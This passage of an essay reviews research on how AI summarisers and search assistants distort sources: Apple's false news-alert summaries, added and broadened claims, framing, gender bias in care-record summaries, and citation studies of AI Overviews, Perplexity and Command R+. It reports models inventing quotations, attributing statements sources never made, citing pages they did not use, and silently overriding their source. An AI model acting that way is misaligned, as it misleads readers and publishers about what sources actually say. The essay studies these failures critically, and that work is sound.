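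Measured error rates also depend on who or what checks the summaries. When Bao and colleagues tested a 2024 version of Vectara's checker on their difficult cases, its balanced accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. It would presumably do better on ordinary documents, but its errors still affect the leaderboard. Physicians who use a draft at work may also notice fewer errors than annotators who have to check every sentence.

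An error rate measured on one kind of document is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another. Someone choosing a summariser will probably learn more from a small test on their own documents, using a definition of error that suits their purpose, than from a leaderboard ranking.

### Apple's summaries of news alerts

By December 2024, owners of the latest iPhones could use Apple's software to summarize their notifications. One BBC News alert was about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson. Apple's software combined the story with several others in a single notification, according to PhoneArena's *One of Apple's AI features is attacked by the BBC*. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the result as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", although Mangione had not done so.

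The false claim appeared with the BBC's logo, as did two others listed in Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). One announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it was played, and the other that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had "come out" as gay. Other publishers had the same problem. Willison reports that a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, became "Netanyahu arrested". In January, a summary of Washington Post alerts wrongly began "Pete Hegseth fired", according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*.

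Saudi Gazette's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) notes that the notifications seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps. So readers had good reason to take the BBC as the principal, in Goffman's terms, of a claim it had never made. The BBC's spokesperson said that audiences had to be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications.

The BBC complained in December. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this was not enough, since a label would leave the false headline in place. In mid-January Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, calling them "temporarily unavailable". It kept summaries for other apps, and The Decoder's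 *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that these now appeared in italics, with a warning about possible mistakes and a way to turn them off from the lock screen. Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that it was working on improvements and would bring the news summaries back in a later update.

A handful of failures among an unknown number of summaries does not give an error rate. The failures also do not represent the best models of the time because, as Willison understood it, the summaries came from a small model running on the phone. But even a low error rate can produce many false headlines when software summarises alerts for many phones, and people may read a notification without opening the article.

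### Why summarisers add material

A model can fill gaps in the source with knowledge from its training. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* recorded 15 cases in which GPT-written summaries supplied information redacted from the original notes. In one, the model replaced the blank with "headache". *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a test of data analysis, found that when a database query returned only part of a patient's medication list, some models added drugs that doctors often prescribe for the same diagnosis. Most of the models in that study did not hallucinate at all.

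A model can also invent a link between two facts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary gave worsening control of a patient's diabetes as the reason for a higher drug dose. The record showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose and had not yet taken the repeat blood test. Reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries.

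Summaries can also go wrong when a model merges separate items. The model has to keep track of which person did what, and this is harder when several stories share one input. FaithBench's passages about two people in the same profession present this difficulty, and Apple's grouped notifications created similar conditions. Of the 191 hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, 33 mixed up unrelated topics. Grouping may have contributed to the Mangione error, but it would not explain why a summary reported a warrant as an arrest.

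Training can also reward an answer that sounds complete over one that leaves a gap. Earlier systems learned to add details by imitating XSum's summaries. Modern chat models also go through alignment training, which adjusts their behaviour towards what developers and users want. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that this training can cause a model to override its source without telling the user.

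Models may hallucinate less when they are explicitly allowed to leave gaps. One of Asgari and colleagues' revised prompts told GPT-4 to write "unknown" when the transcript did not give the status of a medical problem. Major hallucinations fell from four to one in 25 notes. But the prompt also changed in other ways, and the counts are so small that the improvement could be partly chance.

### Is a true addition an error?

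Maynez and colleagues would allow true additions that improve a summary. For example, they said a sports report is more engaging when it reflects an understanding of the game. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applied a similar idea to training by separating true additions from false ones and rewarding a summariser for being factual.

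The opposing view is that a summary also makes a claim about its source. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. If its summary says water is odourless, someone using the summary to check the passage for mistakes will miss this one.

The study of emergency department summaries found seven cases in which the model invented advice about when the patient should return to hospital. Such advice might be medically sound, but the next doctor to read the summary could wrongly believe the patient had received it.

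When people read a summary in place of the document, it is better to use the stricter standard and count even true additions, because readers usually cannot tell which additions are true. The three annotators unanimously judged only about one in nine unfaithful BERTS2S summaries to be true. Newer models have more knowledge to draw on, but in FaithBench's difficult cases, 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition, while 49% contained an unwanted one. A system can put background in a separate, labelled sentence so that readers still know what the document contained.

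## Can a summary with no false sentence still mislead?

A summary with no false sentence can still mislead, as the drug X extract does by leaving out the placebo group. The clearest evidence that real summaries do the same comes from systems that only copied text from their sources and so could not invent anything.

### Copied sentences that change their meaning

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced for 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Two annotators checked each summary against its article. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%.

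One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave thousands of pounds of rubbish there. "That's why", it continued, a team from the Indian army planned to go up and collect some of it. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army team but left out the part about rubbish between them. In its summary, the team seems to be going because most climbers fail. Another system joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", which implies that they died cleaning up. In the article, they died trying to climb the mountain.

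| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "that" or "she" points to something different than in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word points to nothing clear | 15.4% |
| Incorrect connection | Neighbouring fragments imply a link that the article does not make | 1.1% |
| Incomplete connection | A sentence starts with "but", say, and the thing it contrasts with is missing | 10.7% |
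| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

The 30% figure overstates how often these summaries would deceive anyone. Most of the problems are incomplete references and connections, and a reader who sees a stray "but" can tell that something is missing. The other three problems are more dangerous because the text reads smoothly, and they affected at most 10% of the summaries. The last category is also partly subjective. Both annotators called 79 summaries misleading, and only one did for another 70. Existing automatic measures hardly detected this category, with correlations of 0.12 or less.

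Copying was still safer than rewording. In an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, the source did not entail about 30% of reworded summaries from the same news collection. Copied summaries failed that test only through incorrect references or connections, which affected about 5% of them. The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, which usually belong together. The two with the most problems chose the passages that overlapped most with a human-written summary.

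### Two kinds of framing

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words. In the classic demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% preferred the certain option. A second group had the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain option.

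"30 of 100 patients on drug X improved" and "70 of 100 patients on drug X did not improve" are equivalent frames because they state the same fact. Emphasis framing makes different facts prominent. Leaving out the placebo group is emphasis framing because it gives the reader different facts to judge by.

A summary mainly produces emphasis framing, because it contains less than its source and so cannot be equivalent to it. An extractive summary adds framing only through what the system selects and how it arranges it. An abstractive summary can also add equivalence framing, for instance by saying that 70 of 100 people did not improve when the source says that 30 did. An entailment test does not detect either kind of framing.

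### Framing in news summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from small models such as BART to GPT-4. They counted a summary as framed if it used emphasis, omission, loaded wording or assigning blame to present the story through an identifiable interpretation. In one example, the human-written summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold in South Africa as burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article described "a growing scandal".

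Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. To check the votes, an expert labelled 320 of the summaries by hand. The expert judged 77.8% of the summaries with a "framed" verdict to be framed, and 16.3% of those with a "not framed" verdict. Each "framed" verdict therefore counts as 0.778 and each "not framed" verdict as 0.163, and a system's framing rate is the average of these values across its summaries. If half of a system's summaries have a "framed" verdict, its rate is 47%.

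The human-written summaries had a framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did on health and science. Small models often fell below the human rate, perhaps because their summaries were too poor to express any clear interpretation. Models trained on this set of BBC summaries framed less often than the same models without that training, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

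The comparison with people is less secure than it appears. The expert labelled only system-written summaries, so the correction may not be right for human-written ones. Framed texts were also longer on average (147 words against 83), and a longer text has more room for interpretation. Framing can also sway model judges. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the framing of a headline changed how misleading four Chinese models judged it to be, and that showing them the article reduced the bias in their severity ratings by 54% to 80%. The biggest limitation is that Pastorino and Moosavi compared summaries with other summaries. If an article has a strong angle, a summary with the same angle may be faithful.

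*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* compared 41,331 summaries with the 13,777 political articles they were based on, and found that the summaries mostly toned the news down. The articles came from 15 US outlets, and the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet wrote the summaries. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56% got a less angry summary, while only 2% of articles without anger got an angry one. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, and 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

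The toning down was uneven. Summaries softened 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats the two figures were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers showed no such gap. The researchers suspect that some of this unevenness reflects how the original articles expressed their views. Some of the movement towards neutral may also be measurement error, because the automatic labels for slant and anger matched human labels only 80% of the time.

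If an article is an angry attack on a policy, a calm summary misrepresents it, even though many readers would welcome calmer news. The summary also removes a cue that readers could have used to recognise the writer's bias.

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also reports a drift to the centre, but its evidence is weaker. Nine models wrote faithful summaries of 1,000 articles labelled left, centre or right, and Gemini 3 Pro then guessed each article's label from the summary. Even with summaries by the best model, Grok 4, Gemini was right only 44% of the time, against 33% by chance. But Gemini did about as badly on the full articles, so the summaries may have lost very little.

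### Scientific conclusions that become broader

A summary can also keep a finding and drop its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

- a generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no number or "some" to limit it
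- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the people studied
- a recommendation to do something

In one case, researchers wrote that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no other surgical option. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for them. The summary contains no invented patient, number or event, though a strict entailment test might still reject it. The same change turned the clinic's note into "Drug X helps patients improve".

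The table shows what share of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts had at least one broad conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across the models tested, it nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of something and then think of it more, but have not tested this. The prompt could also have produced longer summaries, which have more room for a broad claim, and one was enough for a summary to count as broad. A setting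 that makes a model's word choices less random cut the odds by 76%.

The researchers also compared models with people, using 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries.

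If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many, not nearly five times as many. Some of the gap may also reflect style, since leading medical journals prefer the past tense and the experts may have kept to it out of habit. The study did not judge whether other evidence justified a broader claim. It used the original text as the standard, which is reasonable when someone has asked for a summary of that text.

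Models may broaden scientific conclusions partly because they overrate them. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than laypeople or experts did. The paper suggests that developers may have contributed to this by training models to treat scientific sources as reliable, as a defence against misinformation.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

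It is hard to judge whether a summary omits too much without first deciding what it should contain. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem by changing only the person's gender, which should make no difference to the summary. He took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority's records and made a second version of each, in which "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" or the reverse. He left out records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

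Llama 3's summaries showed no gender differences on any measure, but those by Google's Gemma did. When the text said a man had gone to hospital with a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", Gemma's summary named all three conditions. Its summary of the same text about a woman mentioned a fall and "subsequent health complications". Gemma described other men as having a "complex medical history", but described the matching women as having only a "medical history" or as managing well "despite" their limitations.

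| Gemma's wording | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The overall gaps are modest. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. The most lopsided words tend to be rare, such as "disabled", which it used 18 times for men and once for women. The biggest difference in the table arises because Gemma tended to open women's summaries with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", which may have taken up space that men's summaries used for the needs themselves.

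Rickman also checked for invented diagnoses by searching every summary for 54 medical terms. He found only 18 cases where a summary used a term that was not in the original record. So the differences came mainly from omission, and a reader with only one summary could not notice them. A care manager who ranks people by urgency could still put the man first. The study did not test whether that happens, and both Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024.

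### Whose opinions survive?

Selection has a different effect when the source is many people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented them. The researchers used these ratings to train a judging model, which scored the summaries from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), but more closely than those of any general-purpose language model tested.

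Two of the questions drew 1,000 opinions each, from people who also said whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, those who thought it did got representation scores up to 0.08 lower than everyone else. On how AI was changing their lives, the gap was about 0.02. These differences are small, but the models' overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62.

A second method used a program to pick out opinions that were unusual in content. These opinions scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, whereas randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by at most 0.002. The two methods identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. One person who felt in the minority had written that they were unsure about tariffs and needed more data, as many others had. Another person held the rare view that tariffs helped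 people talk about race, but didn't feel that their view was unusual.

Even an accurate summary of a crowd's opinions will usually represent a view held by one person in a thousand less well than a view shared by hundreds. We can't call this a distortion without a standard for how much space a rare view should get.

### Every summary leaves something out

These faults would be a poor argument against AI summaries in particular if all summaries had them. Any summary omits most of its source, and human writers frame their material too. By Pastorino and Moosavi's measure, BBC journalists framed about half of their political stories.

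Comparisons with human summaries show that a summary has to leave things out, but that much of the distortion is avoidable. The *Journal Watch* experts condensed whole articles without significantly widening their conclusions, while models given the same articles often widened them. The models also differed from one another, which suggests that shortening a text does not force these changes. Claude stayed closer to the abstracts than ChatGPT-4o did, and Llama 3 summarised care records without the gender gap found in Gemma's summaries.

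But these comparisons are with unusually careful writers. The *Journal Watch* writers are specialists who write for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate. The studies of browsers, care records and public opinion had no human-written summaries. A busy social worker might play down women's needs as much as Gemma did, or more. So the evidence supports the claim that several widely used models have distorted their sources more than careful professionals do, but it doesn't show how the models compare with everyone else.

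### What could replace "no omission"?

*Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines two fairness standards for summarizing collections of opinions. Under ratio fairness, the summary has the same mix of groups as the source. Under equal fairness, every group gets the same space, whatever its size. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes a third standard, equal coverage, in which the summary includes the same share of each side's distinct points.

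Suppose 100 people review a phone. The 80 who like it make 10 distinct points between them, and the 20 who dislike it make 15. A summary has room for 10 points.

| Standard | Points for the phone | Points against |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio fairness | 8 | 2 |
| Equal fairness | 5 | 5 |
| Equal coverage | 4 | 6 |

Each of these summaries is fair by one standard and biased by the other two. A reader who wants to know how popular the phone is needs the first, while one who wants to know what might go wrong with it is better served by the third. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) does not recommend any one standard, but it describes a looser version of ratio fairness based on a rule from US employment law. A group counts as under-represented only if its selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the best-represented group.

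Asking a model for balance is not enough to meet even a simple standard. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, told models to count how many reviews or tweets were on each side before summarising them. By one measure, this reduced the mismatch between summary and source from 30.8 to 27.3 for GPT-4o-mini but increased it from 28.0 to 33.9 for a small Llama model.

These rules don't help with the clinic's note, because it has no groups of opinion to balance. Rickman's swap is one way to test a single document's summary, since changing a detail that should not matter should not change it. But a system that always leaves out the placebo group would pass this test.

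A better standard for a single document is that a summary may omit anything except what would change the reader's conclusion. The drug X extract fails because it leaves out the placebo result. "30 of 100 patients improved on drug X and 20 of 100 on placebo, possibly by chance" is enough for a reader who asks whether the drug works, and it is only about half as long as the note. For a reader deciding whether to take the drug, the summary should also mention the two patients who went to hospital. The standard therefore depends on what the reader wants to know, and a system that summarises a page before anyone has asked a question has to guess what that is.

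## Whose claims are the answers an assistant builds from search results?

An AI assistant that searches the web starts with the reader's question, so it has less to infer about what the reader wants to know. But it has to find its own sources, and it often uses several in one answer. Some of its sentences restate a single page, and the claim is still the publisher's. Others combine pages into a claim that no publisher made, or have no support in any page the assistant cites.

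### From question to cited answer

The table follows the question "Does drug X work?" through a typical system.

| Step | What happens | Selecting or writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | A model turns it into search queries, such as "drug X trial results" | Writing |
| Retrieving | A search program finds passages that match the queries | Selecting |
| Ranking | A second program puts the best matches first and drops the rest | Selecting |
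| Reading | The model takes in the remaining passages and relies on some more than others | Selecting |
| Composing | The model words an answer | Writing |
| Attaching citations | The system links sentences to pages | Selecting a page, and claiming that it supports the sentence |

The wording of the query affects every later step. A search for "drug X benefits" will probably find more favourable pages than one for "drug X trial results".

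A lot of selection happens before the model writes anything. For an experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a system that cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. For each question, a keyword search found 30 passages, and a ranking model passed the best five to Command R+, a language model that Cohere trained for this kind of work. Command R+ predicted which passages were relevant and which to cite. It then wrote the answer twice, first without citations and then with them.

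Cutting pages into passages can cause an omission. If a longer version of the clinic's note gave the drug result in one passage and the placebo result in the next, the search might return only the first. The model would then leave out the placebo result even if it summarised its input perfectly.

When a system puts a citation after a sentence, it claims that the cited page supports that sentence, whereas a link in a list of results suggests only that the page may be relevant. The claim of support is the system's own, even when it copied the sentence word for word from the page.

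### Claims that neither page makes

Someone who asks for a summary of a document has already chosen the source. A search assistant chooses the sources for the reader, and a poor choice can mislead even if the answer matches them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, gives an example. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Google's Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president. Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's evaluator objected that these sites did not mention the two constitutional changes behind the length of his presidency. Checking the answer against those pages would not have revealed the omission.

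Joining sources raises a different difficulty. Suppose a search finds two pages about an invented town:

- A clinic's website: "Our clinic in Elmford began prescribing drug X in March 2026."
- A local newspaper: "Hospital admissions in Elmford rose in April 2026."

An assistant could write, "Hospital admissions in Elmford rose the month after a local clinic began prescribing drug X." The two pages together entail this sentence, but many readers will take it to mean that drug X put people in hospital, a claim that appears on neither page. In Goffman's terms, the clinic and the newspaper are each the principal of half the sentence, but neither is the principal of the causal claim it suggests. If the assistant had written "because a local clinic began prescribing drug X", the causal claim would have been explicit, and an entailment test could have caught it.

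Combining sources is also one of the main reasons to use such a system. If one page lists a drug's ingredients and another warns people with a certain allergy to avoid one of those ingredients, the assistant can warn a patient with that allergy not to take the drug. Neither page contains this warning, but it follows from the two together and could prevent harm.

Real answers include weaker inferences. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe an overview in which the 2026 Oscars were "scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m." One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the event's average length as three and a half hours. The estimate may have been sensible, but the word "scheduled" presented it as the organisers' plan.

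An assistant can even turn missing coverage into a claim. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute", attributing to the site a denial that GPB had never made.

### Citation recall and precision

In an early audit of these systems, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany:

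citation precision = (T_full + T_partial) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_full is the number that fully support their statements. T_partial is the number that support part of a statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, if one page says that cycling improves heart health and another says that it lowers cholesterol, and an answer cites both for a sentence listing both benefits, both citations count toward T_partial and the answer isn't penalized for combining them.

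Citation recall and citation precision measure different faults. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If only one sentence in a ten-sentence answer had citations, and they all supported it, the answer would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

The Elmford sentence, with a link to each page, would score 100% on both measures if the annotators read it literally, because each page supports half of it and together they support all of it. The measures can therefore show that an answer's facts have sources without showing that its overall message does.

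Liu and colleagues used 34 human annotators to test Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, with 1,450 queries each. The queries included past Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. These figures describe early products, but later studies still measure both rates.

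### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's material.

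| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All answers | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall result. The other three assistants average about 34% for any significant problem and 18% for sourcing. Across all four, 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy and 14% with context.

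Sourcing problems included missing links, invented links and links to pages that did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some references "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of research without supporting the text. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The others included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

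Text in quotation marks was not always copied from the source either. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article, she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity also attributed a statement to the city council that the BBC could not find in the cited pages or anywhere else.

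Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material, for example by starting a question with "Use BBC News sources where possible". Few people phrase questions this way, and the request may have encouraged assistants to name a broadcaster that had nothing on the subject. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. One of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Still, anyone can check whether a quotation appears in an article.

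In the BBC's own part of the research, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in a smaller BBC study published in February 2025. All four products have changed since mid-2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The EBU still cited the larger study when it called for enforceable accuracy rules in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

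### Two tests of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches, just over half of them about sport, between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the domains that the overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so Google had chosen sources for the overviews separately.

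A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only indirectly or in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
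| Omitted | No page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The study's main result, that 11.0% of claims lacked support, is the sum of the last three rows. One claim rated "incorrect" was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, although according to a cited page the spacecraft would only loop around it. The study counted the claim about when the Oscars would end as "vague", and therefore as supported. If only explicit statements count as support, the share of unsupported claims rises to 15.4%.

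Two people checked 100 of the verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with the model on 98. That is good evidence that the model compared texts accurately, but they saw the same page text as the model, so they could not detect errors caused by missing text. The researchers had not collected pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly flagged, because the cited pages had often changed before the researchers saved them.

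The sites cited in the overviews scored higher for credibility than ordinary first-page results, but there was almost no correlation (0.045) between the quality of an overview's sources and the support for its claims. A model can misreport a reliable page as easily as an unreliable one. Health answers did better than most, with 94.8% of their claims supported.

A second test, which the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times, received more press coverage and produced a much higher figure. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Of 1,609 overviews, about 91% answered correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% were correct but had at least one claim that the cited text did not support.

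| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending US searches | Difficult factual questions |
| Text checked | Cited pages, except social media | Only the passages that the citations pointed to |
| Judge of support | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++, Oumi's own model |
| Human check of the judge | 100 verdicts | 25 overviews |
| Claims with support | 89% | 67% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 42% | At least 39% |

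Some of the gap in the share of supported claims probably exists because the judges saw different text. A claim supported elsewhere on a cited page would pass in the first test but could fail in the second. Webb acknowledges that nobody outside Google knows exactly what text Gemini receives. The two shares of fully supported overviews are close because Xu and colleagues divided each overview into 13 claims on average, while Oumi divided each into about three, so each overview in Xu and colleagues' test had more chances to fail.

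According to TechSpot, Google objected that the test did not reflect real searches. It also objected that SimpleQA contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Errors in SimpleQA's answers would affect the 91% figure but not the comparison between an overview and the pages it cites. The difficulty of the questions matters for both, since pages about obscure facts may be harder to find.

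Oumi also compared overviews for 158 questions before and after Google changed the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. The 37% is a share of all answers in Oumi's own figures, although Search Engine Land reported it as a share of correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42% to 60%. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on one company's judging model. If it is real, Google's answers became more accurate but harder to confirm from the pages cited.

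### Did the model use the page it cited?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to make it, and this distinction also applies to citations. A model can write an answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the page was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

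Some systems write the answer first and then run another search for pages that agree with it, which they add as citations. These citations cannot show what the model relied on, because the system chose them after the wording was final. Other systems, such as Command R+ in the experiment, produce citations along with the text, so these citations could reflect how the model reached its answer.

In the experiment, Command R+ first answered questions with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage that gave it no factual context. They asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for the same phrase.

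| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A model that cited a passage only because it had drawn information from it should rarely have cited the altered passage. The results suggest that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words. The 57% is how often the model cited the altered passage, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of ordinary citations that misreport where an answer came from. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a relevant passage about large penguins might also make the passage seem to support the answer. The experiment used one model from 2024 and did not examine its internal workings to see what had produced the answer.

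For a reader who only wants to check a fact, a page that supports it is enough, even if the model didn't use that page. Whether the model used the page matters more to someone who wants to know why the system gave its answer. If a publisher corrects a page that the model cited but never used, the answer may stay the same. A publisher can also receive credit for a claim that came from the model's training data, or receive none for a claim that came from the publisher's own page.

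### Keeping answers closer to curation

A system can limit new claims by choosing quotations before writing. It copies short passages from the retrieved pages, and a simple text search checks that each passage appears there. The model then writes each sentence with only the relevant quotations as input. Because the software supplied those quotations, it can attach the right links without relying on the model to identify the source of a sentence. The invented council statement in the Birmingham answer would have failed the text search, and a reader would have a few lines to check instead of a whole page.

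The model can still go beyond a quotation, or choose quotations that leave out the placebo group. Limiting each sentence to one page would prevent the Elmford sentence, but also the useful warning about the allergy. Choosing whole documents first protects even less. Command R+ predicted which documents to cite before it wrote, and the planted phrases still led to citations.

Staying close to the source may make an answer less helpful. In Liu and colleagues' audit, systems with more accurate citations produced answers that people found less helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. The researchers hypothesize that some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made the citations more accurate but brought in material irrelevant to the question. The audit covered only four systems, and a model that chose its quotations better might avoid the problem.

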